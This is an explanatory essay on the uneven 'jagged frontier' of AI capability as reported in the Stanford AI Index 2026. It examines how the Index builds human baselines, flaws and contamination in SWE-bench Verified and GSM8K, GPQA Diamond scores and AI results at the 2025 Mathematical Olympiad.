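# The jagged frontier of AI capability in the Stanford AI Index 2026

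## The 2026 AI Index and the idea of a jagged frontier

The AI Index is a yearly report on artificial intelligence that covers research, technical performance, the economy, science, medicine, education, policy and public opinion. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) produces it under a steering committee of academics and people from industry. The Index has followed the field since 2017, according to *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), HAI's summary of the latest edition. The latest edition, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026), is the ninth and came out in April 2026. Its co-chairs are Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California and Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International.

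Five findings in the 2026 AI Index show how uneven AI capability is. The best AI models answered 93% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, more than human experts had, and one system won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Yet the best model at reading analog clocks read only 50.1% of them correctly. AI systems that operate a computer by themselves completed 66.3% of a set of everyday computer tasks. The best robot-control program in a competition completed 12% of the simulated household chores.

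Stanford HAI calls this pattern the "jagged frontier," meaning that the boundary between tasks AI does well and tasks it fails is uneven and does not match how hard people find the tasks.

### How the Index gathers its scores

All five findings come from the technical performance chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The Index team mostly collects scores rather than running the tests itself. Its sources are public leaderboards, data repositories, and AI companies' papers, blog posts and product announcements. The chapter states, "The AI Index assumes that company-reported results are accurate."

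That is a large assumption for a publication whose landing page, *The 2026 AI Index Report*, describes its data as "rigorously vetted." The same chapter mentions cases in which outside testers measured lower scores than a model's developer had announced. The steering committee includes people from companies whose models the chapter ranks, including Jack Clark of Anthropic and James Manyika of Google. None of this shows that any particular score is wrong. The clock and robot figures come from the tests' own leaderboards, so the rule about company results is less relevant to them. The science and computer-task charts use a database kept by the research group Epoch AI.

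The scores describe the field as of early 2026, and some of the charts stop at the end of 2025.

### The vocabulary of AI testing

Most of the systems in the chapter are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to generate text. A vision-language model takes images as well as text and answers in text, so it can be given a photograph of a clock and asked to read the time. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with software tools to complete a task. Stanford HAI's example is a customer-service agent that searches a database, applies a company policy to what it finds and updates the customer's record.

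A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Benchmarks contain mistakes, though how many is hard to say. Stanford HAI reported that 42% of the questions in GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, are invalid, and credited the figure to Truong and colleagues. The figure looks doubtful because the chart behind it has an axis labeled "Precision@50", which ordinarily means the share of real faults among the fifty questions that a detection method ranks as most suspicious. The highest precision the chapter quotes for the same method is 84%, which is exactly 42 out of 50. So 42 may well be the number of bad questions among fifty suspects, in which case the error rate for all of GSM8K remains unknown.

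A human baseline is the score that a stated group of people reached on the same benchmark. "Human level" means something different on each test because the groups differ. The people tested were computer science students on OSWorld, the set of computer tasks, and subject experts on GPQA Diamond, the set of science questions.

A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so high that it no longer separates models. This happened to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, on which OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo scored about one percentage point apart. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with ten answer options per question, the same two models scored nine points apart. By early 2026 MMLU-Pro was becoming saturated too, with the top fifteen models all scoring above 87% and about four points separating first from fifteenth. A saturated test can't help locate the jagged frontier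 because all the leading models look equally good on it.

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can inflate scores because the model can answer from memory. If a model has seen the answers to a famous exam but not to an obscure puzzle, its results will look jagged even if its underlying ability is fairly even. Test makers try to prevent this by using new material. MathArena tests models on mathematics contests soon after they take place, and CaseLaw, a legal benchmark, uses court decisions that postdate most models' training. In 2025 critics said that Meta might have trained its Llama 4 model on test data, which Meta disputed.

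### Where the two phrases come from

The word "jagged" came into use for AI in September 2023, with a working paper by nine researchers from several business schools and the Boston Consulting Group. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) gave consultants realistic work to do with and without GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. They studied ordinary workflows, in which successive tasks look about equally hard, with nothing to show which ones AI can do well. Consultants who use AI do better on tasks inside the frontier. On tasks outside it, the AI's output is poor but plausible, and consultants who rely on it do worse than those without it. In 2023, AI found it easy to come up with ideas, which surprised many people, while some language models still struggled with basic arithmetic.

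The paper by Dell'Acqua and colleagues gives two definitions of the frontier that don't quite agree. In the abstract, the frontier divides tasks that AI does easily from tasks beyond its ability. In the introduction, it divides tasks that people do better with AI from tasks that they do worse with it. These could differ because a tired consultant might benefit from a model that is mediocre at a task, or do worse with a model that is good at it after ceasing to check its output. By the time *Organization Science* published the study in March 2026 (a date given in Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust*, 2026), the abstract had changed to define the frontier by whether AI assistance improves or worsens performance.

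In everyday usage, the phrase came instead to describe what models can and cannot do on their own. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School, one of the nine, was soon using it this way. In a passage that Simon Willison (2024) quoted in July 2024, Mollick advised people to keep an "impossibility list" of things AI cannot quite do yet and to try them again whenever a new model appears.

Three weeks later the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a post on X under the heading *Jagged Intelligence*. He wanted a word for how the best language models could solve complex mathematics problems but also "struggle with some very dumb problems." For example, a model said 9.11 was bigger than 9.9, models made senseless moves at tic-tac-toe, and ChatGPT-4o counted two r's in "barrier", which has three. Melanie Mitchell, in an essay also called *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), explained that such failures seem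 odd because skill at one kind of problem often predicts skill at similar kinds in people, but often doesn't in AI.

It is uncertain whether Karpathy took the adjective from the 2023 paper. Mollick replied to the post by pointing to the paper, and *Phrase*, an entry on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, concludes that the paper probably inspired the coinage. Mollick's reply shows that the paper's phrase came first, but it is weak evidence about where Karpathy got the word, since Karpathy wrote of having come up with it. Later writers tend to credit both. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner traces the term to Mollick's study and adds that Karpathy popularized it.

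The two ideas call for different evidence. A researcher finds the frontier in the consultants' study by comparing the work of people who do a task with AI to that of people who do it without. A researcher can test for jagged intelligence, in Karpathy's sense, with only a model and some questions. Miscounting the r's in "barrier" is an example of jagged intelligence, but it matters to the consultants' frontier only if someone's job depends on counting letters.

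Stanford HAI uses both phrases for the same pair of facts. In the takeaways at the front of the report, the olympiad gold medal and the misread clocks are an example of "the jagged frontier of AI". In the highlights of the technical chapter, they illustrate "jagged intelligence". Both uses are much closer to Karpathy's meaning, because the tests behind the comparison measure AI systems working alone. Stanford HAI notes in the same chapter that most widely used benchmarks leave out human involvement.

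Even Karpathy's meaning does not fit exactly, because he was describing the strengths and weaknesses of a single model. Stanford HAI compares the best score that any AI system has reached on each test, so its jagged frontier describes the field as a whole. Google's Gemini Deep Think won the olympiad medal, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 High was the best at reading clocks, and the robot result came from another kind of system. This combined frontier is smoother than the profile of most single models, because where one model is weak, a stronger rival's score is used instead.

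### Three kinds of unevenness

The broadest kind of unevenness is between fields, and it can appear within a single model. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led the Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The same model scored 8.9% on ClockBench, the clock-reading test.

Performance can also be uneven between similar tasks in one field, and a benchmark called PlanBench gives a clear example. Its problems ask for a sequence of moves that reaches a goal, such as stacking blocks in a given order or delivering packages. In results from Corrêa and colleagues, which Stanford HAI reports, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved all 45 problems of one type, called Spanner, but only 10 of the 45 in another, called Floortile. The researchers then scrambled the familiar words in the descriptions to disguise what the problems were about, which left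 the logic unchanged and the problems no harder. GPT-5's total across all eight types fell by about a quarter, from 205 of 360 problems to 152. LAMA, a conventional planning program that searches through possible moves, solved 204 both times.

For someone using a model, this local kind of unevenness is probably the most troublesome. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2026) treats it as a problem of missing information, since the user may know how good a model is on average but not on the question at hand. Gans illustrates the consequence with a bridge. The pylons are things the model knows, and the longer the planks between them, the more they sag. Suppose half the spans are 2 meters long and half are 8. The average span is 5 meters, but a walker spends 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters. Averaging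 over spans therefore makes the bridge seem safer than it is for the person crossing it.

The arithmetic holds only if the walker covers every part of the bridge equally. Real users can learn where a model fails and avoid using it there, and Gans shows that a user who can see these weaknesses may benefit from a tool that would not be worth using for anyone else. The example illustrates how an average can mislead, but it does not measure how much the averages in the Index mislead.

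Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, tested for local unevenness. They asked 30 versions of language models, most or all of them from 2025 or earlier, 155 open-ended science questions, and had each model keep proposing ideas until it began to repeat itself or stopped making sense. Stronger models varied more from question to question, producing many ideas on some and very few on others. Part of this is surely an effect of the scoring, because the number of ideas has no upper limit and weak models scored near the bottom, where there is little room to vary. The differences between branches of science are more persuasive evidence of unevenness. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on condensed matter physics and less well on nanoscience, while a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was strongest on neuroscience and weaker on fundamental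 physics.

Finally, a model can succeed and fail at the same task on different attempts, partly because language models usually choose their words with some randomness. Benchmark scores often hide this. On τ-bench, where an agent has to help a customer while following a company's rules, Claude Opus 4.5 had the top score in the Index, 70.2%. This is a "pass@1" score, the success rate when the agent gets one try at each task. An agent could score about 70% by solving the same 70 tasks out of 100 every time and never solving the other 30. Another could do so by having a 70% chance on every task. If each agent tried every task four times, the first would succeed on all four tries for 70% of the tasks, and the second for about 24% (0.7⁴), assuming its attempts are independent.

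The chapter has no chart that distinguishes these two agents. It does mention that rewording the prompt moved scores by 4% to 5% on the original MMLU and by about 2% on MMLU-Pro, but that concerns different prompts, not repeated tries. Stanford HAI's phrase that agents "still fail roughly one in three attempts" therefore suggests more than the data can support. The 66.3% on OSWorld means that the best agent failed about a third of the tasks. It does not show whether the agent would do better on a second try at those tasks, or whether it could repeat its successes.

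## How the Index compares AI scores with human performance

The main chart in the technical chapter of the AI Index puts eleven benchmarks on one scale, with a horizontal line for human performance. To make the benchmarks comparable, Stanford HAI takes the best score any model reached on each one in a given year, divides it by the human baseline and multiplies by 100. A model that matched the human baseline gets 100%.

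On GPQA Diamond, the set of graduate-level science questions, the best model scored 93% and the experts 81.2%, so the model's percentage of the human baseline is 93 / 81.2 × 100, or about 115%. On the computer tasks in OSWorld it is 66.3 / 72.35 × 100, about 92%. ClockBench does not appear in the chart, but the same calculation gives 50.6 / 90.7 × 100, about 56%. (Stanford HAI also prints slightly different clock scores, 50.1% and 90.1%, which come to 56% as well.)

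The table adds three benchmarks from the same chapter. MMMU has college-level questions with diagrams or other images, LongBench v2 has questions about very long documents, and GAIA has multistep questions like those someone might give an assistant. The last column shows what a perfect score would come to.

| Benchmark | Best model score | Human baseline | Percentage of the human baseline | Highest possible percentage |
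|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 93.0% | 81.2% | 115% | 123% |
| LongBench v2 | 57.7% | 53.7% | 107% | 186% |
| MMMU | 88.2% | 88.6% | 99.6% | 113% |
| OSWorld | 66.3% | 72.35% | 92% | 138% |
| GAIA | 74.5% | 92% | 81% | 109% |
| ClockBench | 50.6% | 90.7% | 56% | 110% |

### What the percentage leaves out

The best model on LongBench v2 is above the human baseline even though it answered fewer than six in ten questions correctly, while the best system on GAIA answered about three quarters correctly and is well below the baseline. This is because people scored much lower on LongBench v2 than on GAIA. Human experts had only 15 minutes for each LongBench v2 question, and with more time they would probably have scored higher, perhaps enough to put the model below the human baseline.

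A human baseline depends as much on who took the test as on how much time they had. The MMMU baseline is the best human expert's score, so a model that matches it probably scores higher than the typical expert. The OSWorld baseline comes from computer science students, who took a median of about two minutes per task. Office workers who use the same programs every day might have scored higher, and people who rarely use a computer might have scored lower.

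The highest possible value on the scale differs by test because it equals a perfect score divided by the human baseline. It is 123% on GPQA Diamond and 110% on ClockBench. A line that flattens near the maximum may only mean that models have few questions left to get right. If the best model on GPQA Diamond halved its errors, from 7% of the questions to 3.5%, its score would rise only from 115% to 119% of the human baseline.

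The score expected from chance also differs between benchmarks. GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test with four options, so random guessing earns about 25%, which is 31% of the human baseline. Random clicking in OSWorld would earn almost nothing.

### Many models behind one chart

The best score on each benchmark can come from a different model, so neither the chart nor the table describes a single system. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has the table's top score on MMMU, where it nearly matched the best human expert, but it read only 32.2% of the clocks correctly. That is 36% of the human baseline; the 56% in the table is from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 High. The chart's lines also mix models over time, since the best models of 2024 and 2025 may come from different companies.

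The highest of many close scores is also likely to be inflated by luck. On a test with 500 tasks, a score near 75% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so chance may explain part of the top model's lead. Human baselines usually aren't inflated this way because they are typically group averages.

The chart omits some of the weakest results because none of its eleven benchmarks involves reading clocks or controlling a robot. The chapter gives no human baseline for BEHAVIOR-1K, the test of household robots, so its scores can't be expressed as a ratio to human performance.

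### The claim about SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix faults in real software. Each of its 500 tasks comes from an issue, usually a bug report, that programmers have already resolved in one of 12 open-source projects written in Python. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. A grading program then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. The tests in one set failed before the fix and should now pass, and those in the other check that nothing else has broken. The model solves the task only if every test passes.

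The set came out in August 2024 with OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, with three engineers on each task, and removed those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests. Most of the remaining tasks were small repairs. According to Epoch AI, an experienced engineer could finish around 90% of them in under an hour each.

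Stanford HAI writes in the first of the Index's "top takeaways" that performance on this test rose in one year from 60% to "near 100% of meeting the human baseline." The web page for the *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) leaves out the human baseline and gives the rise as "from 60% to near 100% in a single year." The press repeated the shorter version. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026), for example, reports a jump "from 60 to nearly 100 percent." Readers would naturally conclude from this version that AI could now solve almost every task in the test.

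The AI Index 2026 describes AI performance on SWE-bench as "near 100%", but its chart of scores puts the top model, Claude Opus 4.5, at 76.8%, or 384 of the 500 tasks. To reach "near 100%", Stanford HAI must have divided by a human baseline well below 100%.

The chapter gives no value for that baseline, but it can be estimated by assuming that "near 100%" means at least 95%. The baseline was between about 77% and 81% if the best score was 76.8%, or between about 81% and 85% if Stanford HAI used the highest score then in circulation, 80.9%. In either case, the 60% for 2024 would correspond to roughly half the tasks.

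The source of a baseline in that range is unclear. The obvious choice is 100%, since a programmer has already resolved every issue in the set, and that baseline would put the best model at 77% or 81%. Another candidate comes from *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 AI-written fixes and 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of the human-written fixes, so METR treats 68% as the human score and reports each model's approval rate as a percentage of it.

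Stanford HAI is very unlikely to have used the 68% figure as the human baseline. Dividing 76.8 by 68 gives 113%, but according to the chapter, models were still below the human baseline. The two figures are also not comparable, because 76.8% is the share of tasks on which the code passed automatic tests and 68% is the share of fixes that a maintainer would accept.

### Company results and independent results

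Both candidates for the best score, 76.8% and 80.9%, belong to Claude Opus 4.5. The 80.9% appears in *SWE-Bench Verified*, from the score tracker LLM Stats. The 76.8% comes from a leaderboard on which the team behind SWE-bench runs every model with the same simple agent program. The Index itself shows a similar gap for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 77.2% in a timeline of model releases and 71.4% on the leaderboard.

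Both figures may be correct. A company can build an agent program that suits its own model, and the resulting score may fairly reflect what a customer gets. The common program is better for comparing models, because the differences in score then come from the models. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed the new leaderboard results because the AI companies had not reported them themselves.

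Because Stanford HAI accepts company results as accurate, its comparisons can mislead even when every company is honest. They include scores from different setups, and a gap of four to six points between setups is about as large as the gap between first and tenth place on the leaderboard.

The chapter's data ends in early 2026, and Stanford HAI warns that later models may have passed its scores. Two have since done so, with LLM Stats listing Claude Opus 4.7 at 87.6% and Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9%. Both scores are above any human baseline between 77% and 85%.

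### Why OpenAI abandoned the test

By the time the Index came out in April 2026, OpenAI had given up on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it helped create. In February it published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Top scores had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test.

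Its staff picked out 138 tasks that an older OpenAI model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers examined each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, which is 82 tasks:

- In 49 tasks, the tests demanded details that a correct fix did not need. One tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentions, so a working solution that used another name would fail.
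- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for things that the description did not ask for. One description covered a single mathematical bug, but the original programmer had fixed three at once and the tests covered all three.
- The other seven had assorted problems.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that OpenAI selected because a model had trouble with them. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the whole benchmark, and there may be more among the 362 unaudited tasks. If no model could pass any of the 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%.

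Models have gone well past that, which makes OpenAI's other complaint, contamination, relevant. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. Each model could reproduce the original human fix or exact task details for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number.

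The score of 93.9% makes this worry more pressing. A model with that score fails about 30 of the 500 tasks, so it must pass at least 50 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers judged extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. It might pass them by correctly predicting what the original programmers would have done or by reproducing memorized solutions, and it's impossible to tell which from the score alone.

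OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, on which it found fewer and milder signs of contamination. The company had a commercial interest, since a competitor's model was in first place, but its evidence counts against its own models too. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. A rise in scores from, say, 77% to 81% may still mean that models are getting better at programming, but after OpenAI's audit, readers can no longer assume so.

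### The Index's warnings about benchmarks

Stanford HAI does warn readers about such problems. The main chart covers only tasks with structured scoring, and Stanford HAI cautions that these may not represent everything AI has to do in real use. It adds that developers' unusual ways of prompting their models make comparisons unreliable. Audits of popular benchmarks have found poor documentation, no reporting of statistical significance and no scripts for reproducing the results. Tests of robots and of people working with AI are even less developed, partly because a physical task can have many acceptable solutions.

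The chapter also casts doubt on the Arena's rankings. It cites an analysis by Singh and colleagues, who argue that companies can test several versions of a model privately and submit the best. They also found that training on data from Arena-style votes raises scores on tests derived from the Arena. A high rank may therefore partly reflect training toward the preferences of the site's voters.

These cautions are sensible reasons to read the main chart carefully, but the claim in one of them that widely used benchmarks have "error rates up to 42%" is wrong.

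### The 42% error rate

The number comes from Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, who developed a way to find bad questions without reading the whole test. They start with a table that records which models answered which questions correctly. If a test measures a single ability, a stronger model should have a better chance on every question. They express this with the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing:

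P(model *i* answers question *j* correctly) = σ(θᵢ − zⱼ)

Here θᵢ is the model's ability, zⱼ is the question's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Models that get one question right should therefore also tend to do better on the others. A question that strong models miss and weak models get right breaks this pattern, and a common reason is that the official answer is wrong.

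Truong and colleagues applied the method to nine benchmarks. They ranked each benchmark's questions by how suspicious they looked and had experts check the top fifty. Precision@50 is the share of those fifty that the experts found invalid. If the method works at all, this share will be higher than the error rate of the whole test.

Stanford HAI nevertheless describes the values in its chart as the proportion of invalid questions in each benchmark. They are wrong even as values of Precision@50, because Stanford HAI evidently took counts and added percent signs. In the caption to the original chart, Truong and colleagues explain that the number beside each bar is a count of invalid questions among the fifty, and that one question corresponds to 2%. Only even percentages are therefore possible, but the Index has benchmarks at 9%, 23% and 31%. The mistake got through even though Sanmi Koyejo,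 who co-wrote the study, contributed to the chapter.

The 42 for GSM8K is a count of bad questions among 50 suspect ones. The study's version of GSM8K has 997 questions, so the count shows only that at least 4.2% of them are bad. An error rate of 42% would mean about 419 bad questions.

The study has better evidence on the true rate. In an earlier review, Vendrow and colleagues marked 88 of the 997 questions (8.8%) as ambiguous or wrongly answered. Truong and colleagues' own expert found 16 more invalid questions. Adding all 16 brings the total to 104, or 10.4%, though some of them may be grading faults, which the earlier review did not count. Truong and colleagues also cite that review for a figure of about 5%, and don't explain why it differs from 8.8%.

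Grading faults can greatly increase the share of questions counted as invalid. Truong and colleagues found about 30 invalid questions among the first 100 they looked at, but 28 of those were invalid because the automatic grader rejected correct answers over their form. In one example it accepted "$7" and marked "$7.00" wrong. This is a serious defect, but a different grader could fix it without changing the questions. The first 100 questions are not a random sample, so the 30% rate may not hold for the rest.

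Even an error rate of around 10% in a test's questions can change the rankings substantially when the leading models have similar scores. DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score on GSM8K before reviewers corrected the test and the second-highest afterwards.

The Index's main chart includes MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but not GSM8K. Truong and colleagues checked five MMLU subjects, with 565 questions in total, and found that 31 of the 50 most suspicious questions were invalid, so at least 5.5% of the 565 are faulty. Both models and the people whose scores set the human baseline can lose points for correct answers to such questions.

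## Science questions and olympiad mathematics

The Index's claim that AI outscores human experts in science is based on GPQA Diamond, 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. GPQA stands for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A". Its makers wanted questions that an intelligent person could not answer just by searching the web, and they paid experts to check every one.

### How experts wrote and filtered the questions

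One of the makers describes the process in a post on an NYU blog. An expert spent about half an hour writing each question. Two other experts in the same field then tried to answer it, taking about 15 minutes each, and the writer could revise it after the first attempt. Three skilled people from outside the field also tried it, with large bonuses for correct answers, and spent over 35 minutes per question on average. The project cost about $120,000, not counting the maker's own salary.

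Even with unrestricted access to the web, the outsiders answered only 34% of the questions correctly, not far above chance, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). The experts scored 65%, and some of their wrong answers came from their own mistakes rather than bad questions. When an expert's answer differed from the writer's, the expert later described their own mistake about a quarter of the time. Counting those cases as agreement raises the 65% to about 74% (65 + 0.25 × 35).

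The 65% and 74% are for all the questions collected. A question got into Diamond only if both experts answered it correctly, or if one did and the other made a clear mistake. Also, no more than one of the three outsiders could have answered it correctly, according to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), the leaderboard of a company that tests AI models.

### What the multiple-choice format tests

A sample question on Vals AI's page asks which of four energy differences would be large enough to tell apart two quantum states lasting 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. The shorter a state lasts, the less precisely its energy is defined. The uncertainty is roughly ħ (the reduced Planck constant) divided by the lifetime. For the shorter-lived state, this is 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ / 10⁻⁹, or about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts. Only one of the options, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, is larger.

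Someone who has never encountered the principle will probably get this wrong, but the options make the question easier. The right one is over a hundred times larger than the blur and the other three are far smaller, so a very rough estimate is enough. One of the experts who checked the questions similarly said that a solver could have answered another question by eliminating the options that broke certain mathematical conditions.

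A high overall score can also hide large differences between the sciences. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, reports that the model scored 77.3% on GPQA Diamond with one attempt per question. It scored 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. A model that scores 93% overall has much less room for such gaps.

### Three different expert scores

The human baseline in the Index is 81.2%, and Stanford HAI's chart labels it "expert human validators". These experts checked the questions, and their answers decided which ones got into the set. The baseline is probably too high, because a question could qualify only if at least one of its two experts answered it correctly. If 81.2% is simply the share of their answers that were correct, one of the two experts was wrong on roughly 75 of the 198 questions.

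OpenAI recruited its own experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions. They scored lower, at just under 70%, according to a press report that Human Progress quotes in *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. This panel had no part in choosing the questions, so its score is probably a better estimate of how a new group of experts would do. But the panel may have had less reason to try hard than the original experts.

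The third figure, 65%, is PhD experts' score on the full set of questions, before its makers filtered it. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* mistakenly gives it as their score on the 198 Diamond questions.

Which model first beat the experts depends on the baseline. Stanford HAI names OpenAI's o3, which scored 87.7% in late 2024. OpenAI had already claimed that September that o1 beat the experts, and o1's score lies between the two baselines. The Index's top score of 93% is above both, and would be about 133% of OpenAI's baseline, the lower of the two.

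### From exam questions to research

A score of 93% means about 184 right answers and 14 wrong ones out of 198 questions. Some of the wrong answers may be due to flawed questions. Experts who rechecked the set for *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) marked seven questions as unreliable. A model that missed all seven but answered every other question correctly would score 96.5%.

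Models have since come very close to that. The top score on Vals AI's leaderboard was 95.45% in September 2026, and the company no longer runs the test on new models because it is saturated. Artificial Analysis measured 96.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At this level, a higher score may not mean better science. GPQA's creator points out that a model can gain points by predicting the mistakes that question writers make. Models may also gain points from having trained on the questions, which have been public since 2023.

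The scores are still an achievement. When GPQA came out in November 2023, GPT-4 scored 39%. A model that answers nearly all the sound questions has a wide knowledge of three sciences and can apply it over several steps. OpenAI said of o1 that beating PhDs on the test shows only that the model is better at some problems a PhD should be able to solve, and this still seems right for later models.

A researcher also has to decide which questions are worth asking, and usually has no list of possible answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) gives some idea of how much this matters. Olympiad medalists wrote 100 short-answer science questions for the company, and scientists wrote 60 tasks that might come up in a research project. One research task is to explain how changing certain nitrogen atoms in a dye molecule affects its structure and reactivity,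 and how a chemist could make the change. Another model graded each response against a ten-point rubric, and a response passed with seven points or more.

GPT-5.2 scored 92% on GPQA, 77% on the olympiad-style questions and 25% on the research tasks. When OpenAI built the test, it discarded some of the tasks that its own models could already do, which accounts for part of the drop. The 25% is also a pass rate, so a response with six points out of ten counts the same as one with none. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, and newer models may do much better. The test also leaves out a good deal of science, because it does not ask models to come up with new hypotheses or work with real experiments.

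### The olympiad gold medal

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has six problems, each worth seven points and requiring a full proof. In 2025 an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think solved five of them completely, which gave it 35 of 42 points, just enough for gold. It worked entirely in natural language and within the contest's time limit of 4.5 hours. OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved the same five problems.

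A year earlier, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had solved four of the six problems, for 28 points and a silver medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The systems then needed days of computation. Stanford HAI calls the move from silver to gold one of the fastest capability gains in competitive mathematics.

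The seven extra points are weak evidence of greater mathematical ability, although the change in method was large. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) compared the problems using difficulty ratings from Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The five problems that the AI systems solved in 2025 were rated 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25. The sixth was rated 50, which Chen calls "brutal". AlphaProof, the silver medalist in 2024, had solved a problem rated 40, which is harder than any the gold medalist solved in 2025.

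This was partly bad luck. The olympiad usually has two hard problems, but in 2025 it had only one, which was so hard that no AI system found even the right final answer. The new systems had no chance to try a problem like the one AlphaProof had solved. Chen's ratings are one person's judgment, as Epoch AI acknowledges, but the gap between 25 and 40 is wide. The systems' reliability impressed Epoch AI, because each had only one submission and its five proofs had no logical gaps.

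The easiest problem of the 2025 olympiad was the most awkward for AI. It involves covering a triangle of points with straight lines. For all but the smallest triangles, one of the lines must run along a side, and removing that line leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. Chen's solution makes this step in one sentence, while Google's and OpenAI's systems both needed paragraphs of algebra. Epoch AI suspects that language models lack spatial intuition, which is plausible but hard to establish from a few proofs.

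Models that were publicly available at the time did worse. None of those that MathArena tested solved this problem, the easiest in the contest. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro, given several tries, solved the second-hardest, a number theory problem rated 25 that can be solved by persisting with the obvious approach. This is an example of the jagged frontier within a single exam.

In a thread that Willison quoted, Noam Brown of OpenAI stressed that the company's system was a general reasoning model rather than one built for the olympiad. He contrasted the olympiad with the AIME, an American contest in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A computer can check such an answer instantly, while an olympiad proof can run to pages and take experts hours to grade.

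### Right answers and sound proofs

Stanford HAI found that the best models matched or beat the top human contestants on math contests that ask only for an answer. The leading MathArena score on such contests reached 97% in December 2025. But models "still perform well below humans" on contests that ask for proofs, Stanford HAI wrote.

The AI Index takes its main evidence on proofs from IMO-ProofBench, a benchmark of 60 problems that each require a complete written proof. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduced it along with IMO-AnswerBench, which has 400 olympiad problems with short answers. Thirty of the IMO-ProofBench problems are basic, ranging from below olympiad level to medium difficulty, and most of these are reworded versions of existing problems. The other 30 are advanced and make up five complete olympiads. Olympiad medalists wrote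 18 of these for the benchmark, six are altered problems from the 2024 IMO, and six come directly from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad.

Human experts graded each proof from 0 to 7. The suggested marks are 7 for a complete proof, 6 for one with minor errors, 1 for a mostly wrong attempt with some relevant results, and 0 for a worthless one. Graders could give other marks, but the guidelines provide little credit for a partial proof. The final score is the share of all available points.

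The Index describes IMO-ProofBench as having 60 problems, but the scores it reports, from 7.1% to 91.9%, are for the 30 advanced problems only. This is clear from Gemini Deep Think's score of 65.7% in the Index's chart, which Luong and colleagues give as its score on the advanced set. They give 89.0% for the basic set. The 30 advanced problems are worth 210 points, so OpenAI's GPT-5.1, at 7.1%, earned 15 points, equivalent to about two complete proofs. Google's Aletheia, at 91.9%, earned 193.

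The table shows how five models did on short answers and on proofs.

| Model | Short answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think (gold medal version) | 80.0% | 89.0% | 65.7% |
| Grok 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 18.6% |
| o4-mini (high reasoning) | 67.9% | 37.6% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 59.0% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.8% | 29.0% | 3.8% |

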